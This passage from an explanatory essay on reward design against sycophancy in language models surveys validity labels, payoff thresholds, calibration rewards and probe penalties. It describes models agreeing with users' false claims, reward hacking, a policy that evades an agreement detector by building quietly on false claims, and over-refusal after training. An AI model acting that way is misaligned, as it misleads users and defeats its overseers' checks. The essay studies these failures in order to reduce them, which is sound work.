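A claim can be mostly right but too strong. *Peerify* (2026), which presents a benchmark for checking reviewers' claims about scientific papers, gives the example of a reviewer who writes that a method outperforms all baselines when it outperforms most of them. The benchmark grades this claim "partially supported". Under the AVeriTeC guidelines, however, a claim that Alice has *always* supported industrial subsidies is refuted if she once opposed them. Either grade is defensible, since "all" and "always" are false but most of what the user believes is true. In conversation, the useful reply to either claim confirms what is right and names the exception. "Partially valid" describes that reply better than "invalid", which could lead a reward to favour a flat contradiction.

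Other claims are literally true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when she has only run unopposed. AVeriTeC gives these claims the same grade as claims on which sources disagree, but a reply should add the missing fact in the first case and explain both sides in the second. The seven labels separate the two, with misleading claims labeled "partially valid" and disputed ones "contested".

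When the evidence has changed, old and new sources can look like a dispute. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) has a category for conflict due to outdated information, separate from conflicting opinions or research findings. If newer facts have replaced older ones, a claim that was once true is now invalid rather than contested. The label also depends on the period the claim covers. AVeriTeC's annotators had to refute "Poland has had no terror attacks" because there were none before 2015 but some afterwards. The same claim limited to the years before 2015 would be valid. Labels therefore need dates, because a developer who reuses old ones may penalise a model for accepting a user's correct news.

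A message may also contain several claims, and Chatbot Arena conversations contained 2.5 on average in the audit of preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade each claim separately, then label the whole response by its worst safety-critical assessment. Ties go to the claim with the higher stakes, and then to the more severe type of response. Suppose a user writes that exercise is good for the heart, that turmeric cures arthritis, and that they are therefore stopping their prescribed medicine. A reply fails if it rightly praises exercise but goes along with the rest. Averaging the grades would let agreement with harmless truths hide the dangerous endorsement. However, a reply with one serious mistake gets the same label as one that endorses everything, so a reward based on this label alone could not favour the better reply.

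Splitting a message into claims can also lose the connection between them. AVeriTeC's guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election because she always supports cheese subsidies." Both halves could be true even if the "because" is false, so annotators label the causal link.

### Openness and stakes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues add two kinds of label that do not describe the evidence. One is the user's openness to feedback, which is low if the user wants validation, is defensive or treats the matter as settled, and high if the user invites criticism or is still thinking it over. Mixed signals count as medium.

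The reward could take into account how open a user is to correction, because a correction only helps if the person takes it in. Someone who is upset may stop reading after a blunt contradiction, while someone who asks for criticism of a business plan wants more criticism than usual. But many signs that a user is not open to correction are also forms of pressure on the model to agree. If the model earned a higher reward for agreeing with such users, it would learn to give in to the people who insist most.

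Models already tend to agree more readily with users who seem closed to correction. Across 14 models, the average rate of unwarranted agreement was 34.2% when users showed low openness, 16.6% at medium and 14.0% at high. Openness may not explain the whole gap, because the messages also differed in other ways. Still, a reward that made allowances for closed users would push models further in this direction. It is better to have the model decide whether to correct a user based on the evidence, and use the user's openness only to choose the wording. A developer could also train on more messages from closed users, since models give unwarranted agreement most often in response to them.

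Graders label the stakes of each kind of mistake as low, medium or high, according to how much harm it could do. Agreeing with a user who is wrong might do no harm, or it might endanger their health. Challenging a user who is right might mildly annoy them, or it might lead them to abandon a sound medical decision. Graders judge the stakes for the particular user, not for the most vulnerable person imaginable.

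Stakes have a better claim than openness to affect the reward, because they determine how sure a model should be before it agrees. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the cost of wrongly agreeing and B the cost of wrongly pushing back. The expected cost of agreeing is (1 − p) × A, and that of pushing back is p × B. Agreement is the better choice only when

p > A / (A + B).

If wrongly agreeing with a claim and wrongly correcting it are equally harmful, the threshold for agreeing is a 50% probability that the claim is true. If wrong agreement is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. A model can also express uncertainty or suggest asking a doctor, which is often best when both mistakes are dangerous.

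Multiplying the rewards on high-stakes prompts would change training under Dr. GRPO but not under standard GRPO, which removes the scale of the scores. Under either method, stakes can still affect training by changing which response scores highest.

### Labels or a probability?

The threshold needs a probability, which the seven labels do not provide. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, scores claims from −1 to 1, with values in between for degrees of uncertainty. Such scores are easy to average across graders, and a slightly wrong score counts as a smaller error than a complete reversal. With labels, a tiny change in the evidence can move a claim across a boundary and change which response earns the reward. However, VeriTaS still divides the scale into seven bins when language models rate the claims.

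A single score doesn't show why a claim received it. An unsupported claim and a contested one might both get 50%, but the model should respond to the first by saying there isn't good evidence and to the second by describing the dispute. Scores for partly true claims can also be ambiguous. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses the same range as VeriTaS, but its score of 0.5 means that part of the claim is probably true and evidence for the rest is missing, while the same score in VeriTaS means uncertainty. A probability of truth is also not much use for moral claims such as "eating animals is wrong".

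Probabilities make it possible to grade how much a model changes its mind. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's shifts in belief with Bayes' rule, which separates sycophancy from reasonable updating without needing to know the right answer. Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% chance, and the user supplies evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true. The odds should rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%. The model has gone too far if it moves to 90%, and has ignored the evidence if it stays at 30%. *BASIL* also proposes two fine-tuning methods that reward Bayesian updating.

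*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that in real conversations, the model's initial confidence and the strength of the user's evidence are usually unknown. Consistent updating also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model that begins 95% sure of a false claim can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still agree with it. For claims that evidence can settle, a developer could record both a validity label and a probability. The label would distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence, and the probability would show how close the decision was, but the grader would have to get two judgments right for each claim.

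## How is a response scored against those grades?

A validity label describes the user's claim, so a scorer must also determine how the response treats that claim. Many responses neither agree nor disagree outright. They ask a question, change the subject, or help the user act on the claim without commenting on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort responses into seven types, then use the type and the claim's label to decide whether the response was appropriate. They used this scheme to evaluate models and audit datasets, but used different rubrics to train models in their GRPO experiments.

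### Seven types of response

Suppose a user writing a travel guide wants to include the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The replies in this table are invented.

| Score | Response type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge | "That's a myth, so leave it out." |
| 1 | Soft challenge | "I'd double-check that, as it may be a myth." |
| 2 | Clarifying questions | "Where did you read that?" |
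| 3 | Neutral | "The wall is a popular subject for guides." |
| 4 | Omission | Suggests a better title and ignores the error |
| 5 | Implicit validation | Writes a paragraph that builds on the claim |
| 6 | Explicit validation | "Yes, you can see it from space!" |

The score measures how far a response leans towards the user's view, not how good the response is. The lookup table defines whether that lean is appropriate for the claim's validity. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as over-correction. Validating an invalid claim, or challenging it too weakly, counts as unwarranted agreement.

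The scoring does not count warmth as agreement. In one of the paper's examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. The sycophantic reply sympathises and goes along with the plan. The better reply also sympathises, but it distinguishes an honest review from fake ones and suggests reporting the landlord to the housing authorities.

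An LLM judge assigns the labels and response types, so its mistakes affect the verdict. Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses for unwarranted agreement, and the judge matched their majority view on 92% of them. In all 24 mismatches, the judge flagged a response that most of the researchers considered acceptable, and it did this for about one in seven such responses. A developer who used these flags as penalties would push a model to challenge users somewhat more than people think necessary.

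The researchers' evaluation set contains no valid claims, so it would not reveal whether a model wrongly challenges them. A model that challenged everything would get a perfect score for avoiding unwarranted agreement.

### Turning the table into a reward

To train a model with such a table, a developer has to put a number in each cell. The simplest choice is 1 for an appropriate response and 0 for any other, but this treats all mistakes as equally bad and doesn't specify how sure the model should be before it agrees. Here is an invented set of scores for a claim that is either true or false.

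| Response | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | +1 | −3 |
| Qualify | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Correct | −1 | +1 |

"Qualify" stands for a response that expresses uncertainty or gives the case on both sides. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the model can tell about it. The expected rewards are:

- agree: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3
- correct: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p
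- qualify: 0.2

Correcting beats qualifying when 1 − 2p is more than 0.2, which means p is below 0.4. Agreeing beats qualifying when 4p − 3 is more than 0.2, which means p is above 0.8. So the best policy is to correct the user when p is below 0.4, agree when it is above 0.8, and qualify in between.

The reward depends only on each claim's recorded grade, so the model doesn't need to be told what p is. If 70% of the claims that look about equally plausible to the model are true, qualifying those claims will earn the most reward over many examples.

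The thresholds depend on the payoffs. Let A be the penalty for agreeing with a false claim, B the penalty for correcting a true one, and q the reward for qualifying. A right answer still earns 1. The model should correct the user when p is below (1 − q) / (1 + B) and agree when p is above (q + A) / (1 + A), if the first threshold is no larger than the second.

| Payoffs | Correct below | Agree above |
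|---|---|---|
| Original (A = 3, B = 1, q = 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Wrong agreement costs 9 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Wrong agreement costs 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wrong correction costs 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Wrong correction costs nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qualifying pays 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

A developer worried only about sycophancy might penalise wrong agreement but not wrong correction. The model would then do best by correcting every claim with less than an 80% chance of being true. When p is 0.75, it would contradict users even though they are right three times out of four, and it would have no reason to qualify anything.

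The reward for qualifying is the same for every claim, so the model may learn to hedge on all claims before it learns to check any of them. Suppose half of the claims are true and the model can't yet tell which. Agreeing with everything earns −1 on average, correcting everything earns 0, and qualifying everything earns 0.2. Once every response in a GRPO group hedges, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing further from it. Making the reward for qualifying depend on the validity label would help. A balanced answer could then earn full marks on a contested claim and very little on 18 − 12 = 6.

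### How GRPO changes the thresholds

These calculations assume that training responds to the average reward. Standard GRPO doesn't quite fit this assumption, because it divides by the standard deviation within each group, and the groups for false claims have a wider spread of rewards.

In a group with equal numbers of the three responses, the standard deviation is about 0.82 if the claim is true and about 1.73 if it is false. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the heavy penalty for wrong agreement more than it shrinks the other payoffs. When the resulting advantages are averaged over true and false claims, correcting now beats qualifying only when p is below about 0.24, and agreeing wins when p is above about 0.66.

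If the groups contain only agreement and correction, the penalties have no effect. The gap between the two advantages is the same size for a true claim as for a false one, whatever the payoffs are. The threshold is therefore 0.5 instead of the 2/3 implied by the example's payoffs, and a −3 penalty chosen to make the model cautious adds no extra caution. Dr. GRPO keeps the intended thresholds because it leaves out the division.

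### Rewarding honest confidence

A payoff table with three possible responses gives the model a reason to sort claims into three bands. A developer can also ask the model for the probability itself and score its answer with a proper scoring rule, which gives people or models their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe.

The Brier score is a common example. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. Lower scores are better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score as a penalty in a training method called RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns

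reward = correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0 if the model says it has no confidence in it and −1 if the model is certain.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². Its slope with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the reward peaks when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

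| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

A model can't raise its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Doing so makes the penalty zero, but the total reward is also 0. With honest confidence, the expected reward simplifies to p², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

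Damani and colleagues prove that the same guarantee holds for other proper scoring rules if they are bounded, meaning that the penalty can't grow without limit. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it is unbounded and does not have this guarantee. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula above, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The model would score higher on average by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

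The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They made the evidence incomplete in two-thirds of the examples by removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

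| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little or no loss of accuracy. On six other datasets, it roughly halved the original model's calibration error, while the ordinary reward slightly increased it. But the remaining error averaged 21 points, which is large, so a developer shouldn't assume that calibration learned on one kind of claim will carry over to another.

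This reward was used in training, but for answering questions that contained no user opinion, so the experiment does not show whether the stated confidence would change when a user insists on a wrong answer. The method also needs an outcome to score against, so it cannot be used for moral claims.

For claims with an outcome, honest confidence reports would let a developer choose how confident the model must be before it agrees with a user. The developer could require more than 60% confidence on a trivial matter and more than 92% on a medical one, without retraining the model. However, the wording of a response might not match its reported confidence. A response could tell the user "You're absolutely right" and then report 55% confidence, and the Brier penalty would apply only to the number.

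### When a confidence bonus rewards overconfidence

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a source document supports a claim. Part of the model's reward depends on its stated confidence. A right verdict earns 0.15 times the confidence, and a wrong verdict loses 0.10 times the confidence. The expected reward is therefore highest at full confidence when the verdict has more than a 40% chance of being right, and at zero confidence when the chance is lower, although the paper describes the formula as rewarding calibrated confidence.

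If the verdict has a probability p of being right, the expected payment is

0.15pc − 0.10(1 − p)c = c × (0.25p − 0.10).

When p is above 0.4, the bracket is positive and each increase in confidence raises the expected reward. The model has only two possible verdicts, so one of them always has at least a 50% chance of being right. Its best strategy is to claim 100% confidence every time, even when it is guessing. Making the penalty as large as the bonus wouldn't fix this, because the model would still do best by claiming full confidence in any verdict with more than a 50% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids the problem by squaring the error, so that raising confidence from 90% to 100% lowers the expected reward unless the model is almost certain.

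The reward for confidence is the same whether the verdict is "supported" or "not supported", so it doesn't directly favour either one. Similar rewards for a chatbot would encourage confident agreement and confident correction alike.

The confidence term is also a small part of the total. Yuan and colleagues base 70% of the main score on the process, which covers output format, the matching of claim and source passages, and reasoning steps. The other 30% goes to the verdict and a diagnosis of any error. They estimate that a response with good reasoning but the wrong verdict would score about 0.63, while one with poor reasoning but the right verdict would score about 0.28.

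With this reward, GRPO raised the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 64.9 to 69.0 on the main test. A reward of 1 or 0 for the verdict alone produced no progress in 350 steps. The researchers say this was because most responses scored 0, which left GRPO with nothing to compare. This explanation is only partly convincing, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the more detailed reward worked better. They report that five to seven responses in a typical group of eight scored 0, but the GRPO formula gives even a single success among eight a strong advantage of about 2.6. Learning stops only in groups where all eight responses score the same.

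Rewarding a conversational model more for tidy reasoning than for the right verdict would be risky. The model could get most of the reward for a well-organised argument in support of a user's false claim if the scorer missed the flaws in the argument.

### Paying for the evidence as well as the verdict

Veri-R1, which trains models to search for evidence and grade claims, handles this differently. Its reward has three parts:

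reward = label score × validity weight + evidence score + format score.

The label score is 2 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The format score is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The evidence score is the number of correct pieces of evidence the model cites, divided by the number of distinct pieces in either its list or the answer key, so citing irrelevant material lowers it.

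The validity weight guards against lucky guesses. For claims that the evidence supports or refutes, the weight is 1 if the model cites all the evidence in the key, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise.

| Model's output | Label × weight | Evidence | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refute", cites all three | 2 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Refute", cites two | 2 × 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
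| "Support", cites all three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Refute", cites one | 2 × 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The right verdict with a single piece of evidence scores lower than the wrong verdict with all three. This is harsh, but a "refute" verdict based on one relevant sentence may well be a guess. The best score still requires the right verdict, whereas a reward for evidence alone would score the first and third outputs equally.

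The weight is always 1 when the correct label is "not enough info", since such claims often have no evidence to find. If the model has found less than half of the evidence, "support" or "refute" earns no label points, even if correct, while "not enough info" can still earn both points. This encourages the model to report when a search has failed.

Training raised label accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and He and colleagues' models often beat larger ones. When they removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed, they found that the evidence score helped models identify the right evidence and the validity weight discouraged reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

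A developer could give a chatbot full marks for agreeing with or correcting a user only if the response rests on the right reasons. "You're right" would earn less than an explanation of why the user is right. But the developer would have to list the relevant evidence for each claim, which is much more work than labeling the claim.

### Different rewards for different states of the evidence

Veri-R1 models output a label, but a chatbot has to give a suitable reply. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards for suitable replies to questions about scanned rooms. Their method, HORN, classifies each question by the state of the evidence and rewards a different behaviour for each state.

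| Evidence | Example | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | "What colour is the chair?" (there is one chair) | Answer directly |
| Ambiguous | "Where is the window?" (there are two) | Ask which one, or describe both |
| Unobserved | "What is in the closed cabinet?" | Say that the scan can't show this |
| Contradicted | "What colour is the unicorn on the table?" | Reject or correct the premise |

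The unicorn question is close to a common form of sycophancy, in which a model accepts a false assumption instead of challenging it. The researchers tested three existing models. Two correctly said no when asked directly whether there was a unicorn on the table, but all three named a colour when asked what colour the unicorn was.

HORN samples six responses to each question and computes two rewards. The task reward ranks the responses against one another. Responses that use the wrong behaviour get 0, and the rest score higher if they get the facts right. The second reward follows rules for each type of question, such as giving credit for a correction when the scene contradicts the premise. HORN combines the two rewards, with a fixed weight on the second. The model learns the categories through these rewards and sees only the scene and the question when it answers.

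The researchers added a third ingredient, called replay, which mixes in ordinary supervised examples of direct answers to answerable questions. The table shows how often responses passed. To pass, a response had to show the right behaviour and make no unsupported statement about the scene. All versions started from a model that had already received supervised training on a sample of the questions.

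| Training | Ambiguous, unobserved or contradicted | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 68.6% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| HORN | 75.1% | 79.3% |
| HORN without the category rules | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| HORN without replay | 77.1% | 68.5% |

The category-specific reward accounts for most of HORN's advantage over ordinary GRPO. Without replay, the model did slightly better on the difficult questions but lost almost 11 points on the answerable ones, because it learned to refuse too readily. So even a reward that specifies the right behaviour for each state of the evidence can lead a model to respond the same way regardless of the evidence if it is no longer trained on ordinary cases.

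The results for contradicted premises are weaker than the overall figures. Compared with the same model before any training on these questions, HORN raised the pass rate for false claims about where objects are from 9% to 99%. The rate fell from 70% to 68% for objects that don't exist, such as the unicorn, and stayed at about 52% for false claims about an object's attributes. Supervised training had lowered the last two rates, and HORN recovered only part of the loss for missing objects.

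Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model was recognising trick questions from their wording alone. When they removed the scene and left only the text, the pass rate on the difficult questions fell from 75.1% to 33.2%, so the model was relying heavily on the scene. A similar test would be useful for a chatbot trained to correct users, because false claims in its training set may have a recognisable style.

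### Maintain, retract or correct

A model may also have to decide whether to stand by or correct its own claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct its own factual errors, using rewards derived from a model's internal activations.

The system uses probes, small models trained to read a particular property from a language model's activations. One probe finds factual claims in the language model's writing, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high enough, the system asks the language model to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and to write a response that does so.

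Two further probes score the repairs, one for retractions and the other for corrections. They need to be separate because a correction must identify the mistake and replace it with something specific and true, whereas a retraction only has to withdraw the claim properly. The final reward is the probe's score multiplied by an LLM judge's ratings for legibility and substance, so a correction that the probe scores near 0 gets almost no reward, however well written it is.

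The researchers trained the probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked claims using web search. Running the probes cost about 90 times less per reward than using Gemini. During the policy's training, the probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. This should make it harder for the policy to earn reward by changing its activations, although it could still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly.

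The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but not all of that came from training. The system also monitored the model's writing, inserted repairs into it, and picked the best of 32 attempts at each repair. About 10 points of the reduction came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from placing the repairs in the text, where they influenced what the model wrote next, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. When the researchers kept the repairs out of the text, the total reduction was 31%, about the same as with the original model plus monitoring and inserted repairs.

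Deciding whether to maintain, retract or correct a claim resembles deciding whether to agree with, qualify or correct what a user says, so Prasad and colleagues' method might offer a way to reward responses to users without calling an expensive judge each time. But their system handles claims that a probe has already flagged as suspect. Many of the things users say are true, so the reward would depend just as much on recognising when the model should leave a claim alone.

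## Can the bias be removed by penalising agreement?

Grading every claim and scoring every response against the grade takes a lot of work. An easier fix is to keep the existing reward model and subtract a penalty from the score whenever a response agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the penalty should be, but did not train a model with it.

### The smallest penalty that works

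Take the earlier case of a false claim and two possible responses, where p is the starting chance of agreement, d is the reward gap in its favour and k is the weight of the reward. Subtracting λ from every agreeing response shrinks the gap to d − λ, so

new agreement = p·e^(k(d − λ)) / (p·e^(k(d − λ)) + 1 − p).

When λ equals d, the exponentials become 1 and the new rate of agreement is p. With a starting rate of 30% and a gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 holds agreement at 30% for any value of k.

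Real responses have many different scores. Let m₁ be the average of e^(k × reward) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its correcting ones. Before rescaling, training multiplies the total probability of agreement by m₁ and that of correction by m₀. The penalty multiplies the first of these by e^(−kλ), and the two balance when

λ = (1/k) × log(m₁ / m₀).

If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and the right penalty is zero.

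When scores vary, the penalty needed depends on how strongly training optimises for them. In the earlier example with one excellent correction in ten, the average gap is 0.7, but a penalty of 0.40 is enough at k = 0.5 because the rare excellent correction already offsets part of the bias. By k = 1 it offsets all of the bias, so no penalty is needed.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the single policy closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting policy. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution departs from another. The penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing response and nothing from corrections, so it doesn't change how responses compare within each group. If the reward model gives clearer writing a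 higher score, clearer responses still score higher within each group.

The proof assumes that every response either agrees or doesn't, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the developer has a reliable detector of agreement. Its target is also modest, since a model that agrees with a false claim 30% of the time before training will still do so 30% of the time afterwards. Reducing that rate to 5% at k = 1 would take a penalty of about 2.6 instead of 0.5.

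The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user's stance is false, so the developer still has to know which prompts those are. Shapira and colleagues also give a simpler version with a single λ, because computing a separate value for each prompt would take a lot of computation and the values might not carry over to new prompts. The developer needs the same knowledge to use this version, and its guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the policy initially agrees 50% of the time with each of two equally common false claims, and the gap is 1 for the first claim and 0 for the second. At k = 1 the shared penalty is 0.5, which keeps average agreement at 50% but raises agreement with the first claim to 62% and lowers agreement with the second to 38%.

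### What a blanket penalty does to true claims

A developer without labels might penalise agreement on every prompt. The next table shows the effect on a true claim that the policy initially accepts 70% of the time and a false claim that it initially accepts 30% of the time. Agreement scores 0.5 points more than correction for both claims.

| Claim | k | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1.0 |
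|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, starts at 70% | 1 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| False, starts at 30% | 1 | 41% | 30% | 21% |
| True, starts at 70% | 5 | 97% | 70% | 16% |
| False, starts at 30% | 5 | 84% | 30% | 3% |

At k = 1, a penalty of 1.0 cuts agreement with the false claim to 21%, but the model accepts the true claim only 59% of the time. At k = 5, the model almost never agrees with the false claim, but it disputes or fails to endorse the true one in 84% of responses.

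The example is unfavourable to the penalty because it assumes the same reward gap for both claims. If the reward model also rewards accuracy, the gap should be larger when the user is right. Suppose it is 1.5 for the true claim and 0.5 for the false one. A penalty of 1.0 then leaves gaps of +0.5 and −0.5. At k = 1, agreement with the true claim rises to 79% and agreement with the false one falls to 21%. Any penalty between 0.5 and 1.5 would raise agreement with the true claim and lower agreement with the false one.

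A blanket penalty can therefore fix a reward model that distinguishes true claims from false ones but scores agreement too highly on both. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which accepted nearly all right suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones, might be such a model. DeBERTa accepted both at about the same rate, so a constant penalty would probably make it reject more right suggestions along with the wrong ones. To find out which case applies, a developer has to measure the gaps on a sample of claims known to be true or false. Gaps also vary between prompts, and no single penalty works if they are larger on some false claims than on some true ones.

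Standard GRPO makes the size of the penalty harder to control, because it removes the scale of the scores. Suppose that, within a group, all agreeing responses get the same score and all correcting responses get a score 0.5 lower. A penalty of 0.4 on agreement then leaves the training signal unchanged, while a penalty of 0.6 completely reverses it. More varied scores would make the change more gradual, but a penalty derived from the formula above would still not have its intended effect.

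### Agreement that the detector misses

Responses can endorse a claim implicitly. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge, a small trained classifier or a probe on the model's activations to detect agreement. They warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

Suppose the policy responds to a false claim by openly endorsing it 20% of the time, quietly building on it 10% of the time, and correcting it 70% of the time. The reward model scores these responses 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and the detector catches only open endorsement.

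| | Open endorsement | Quiet endorsement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| k = 5, no penalty | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| k = 5, penalty of 1.0 on open endorsement | 1% | 51% | 48% |

The penalty nearly eliminates open endorsement, but in half of its responses the model now builds on the false claim without openly endorsing it. This is still better than no penalty, which leaves only 18% corrections. However, the detector would show agreement falling from 20% to 1%, when the true rate had risen from 30% to 52%.

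### Reading the penalty from the reward model's activations

A developer can also look for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model instead of in the text. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, made an early attempt. They trained a linear probe to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses using the reward model's activations, then scored each response by

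reward − λ × probe score.

The probe score is positive for responses that look sycophantic and negative for others, so it penalises the former and gives the latter a bonus. The researchers set λ so that, across responses to the same poem, the probe term varied about three-quarters as much as the reward.

Papadatos and Freedman's first training data consisted of opinions about research on language, with agreement labelled sycophantic and disagreement labelled non-sycophantic. A probe trained only on these gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement. They did not want to penalise a model for agreeing that the earth is round, so they added movie reviews whose sentiment was clear. For these, a response counted as sycophantic only if it repeated a user's mistake about the sentiment. They had to put information about the evidence into the probe's training labels, even though the final formula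 has no term for it.

They tested the penalty on feedback about poems. The user said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than feedback given without a stated opinion. They measured sycophancy as the difference between how often this happened for liked poems and for disliked ones. Starling-LM, a chat model they examined separately, gave more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, a difference of 63 percentage points.

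The main test used best-of-N selection with up to 32 responses from another chat model, OpenChat-3.5. With the ordinary UltraRM reward model, the difference grew as the number of sampled responses increased, but with the probe penalty it shrank. A second reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced the difference without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

Papadatos and Freedman's result is good evidence that a probe can make selected responses depend less on a user's stated taste. Shapira and colleagues cite it as empirical support for the penalty they derived, but it is weaker evidence for that. Papadatos and Freedman applied their probe to every response, not only where the user was wrong, and a user's opinion of a poem is not correct or incorrect. They also selected among finished responses instead of training a policy, and training would have had more opportunity to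 produce text that the probe scores wrongly.

The poem test also doesn't measure whether feedback is accurate. In the poem examples used to train the probe, the non-sycophantic response was always neutral feedback, whether or not the user liked the poem. A model that gave lukewarm feedback on everything would show no difference between liked and disliked poems, so it would look unbiased. But its feedback would be wrong for a user who had written an excellent poem and was right to be pleased with it.

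Training against a probe can go wrong. A small student experiment used GRPO on multiple-choice questions where the user always suggested the wrong answer. One version of the reward subtracted both an LLM judge's deference score and a probe's measure of sycophancy in the model's activations. Training lowered the probe's measure by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's score hardly changed and accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. Penalising the judge's score alone had raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The experiment tried the combined penalty in a single run with one weighting, so it doesn't show how common this failure is.

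### Deleting the agreement direction

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the reward model's sensitivity to agreement. They found the direction in the model's final-layer activations that separates responses repeating the user's suggested answer from responses giving another answer, and deleted it before the model computed its score. If the score is a simple weighted sum of the final activations, as it usually is, deleting the direction amounts to subtracting a probe score with a fixed weight. The method therefore closely resembles the probe penalty, except that the reward model's own weights set λ.

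They tested five reward models on four sets of questions. The table shows each model's average across the four sets, weighted equally. "Wrong suggestions" covers questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. "Right suggestions" covers questions that it got wrong without one, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier acceptance rates for right suggestions.

| Reward model | Accepts wrong suggestions, before → after | Accepts right suggestions, before → after |
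|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell by an average of about 6 points, and acceptance of right ones by about 24. Some of the drop in accepting right suggestions comes from ignoring the user, since a reward model that can't identify the answer on its own can't benefit from a suggestion it disregards. But a user's suggestion is often useful evidence, and the reduction in wrong agreement is too small to justify giving it up.

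In three of the 20 combinations, deletion increased wrong agreement. The worst was AllenAI-Llama-8B on grade-school mathematics, where acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% while acceptance of right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. A constant penalty for agreement would have lowered both rates, so the deleted direction must have carried something besides agreement, perhaps part of the signal the model used to recognise right answers.

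The same technique worked much better on simpler biases. Deleting a direction for length reduced the correlation between length and reward in DeBERTa from 0.61 to 0.07, with little loss of general accuracy. Agreement is harder to remove because a reward model should sometimes reward it. Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the final layer to separate helpful from harmful agreement. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, these scored between 0.49 and 0.77, while the classifiers for length and other simple biases scored up to 1.00. A more complex classifier, or one trained on an earlier layer, might do better.

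### What laboratories have disclosed

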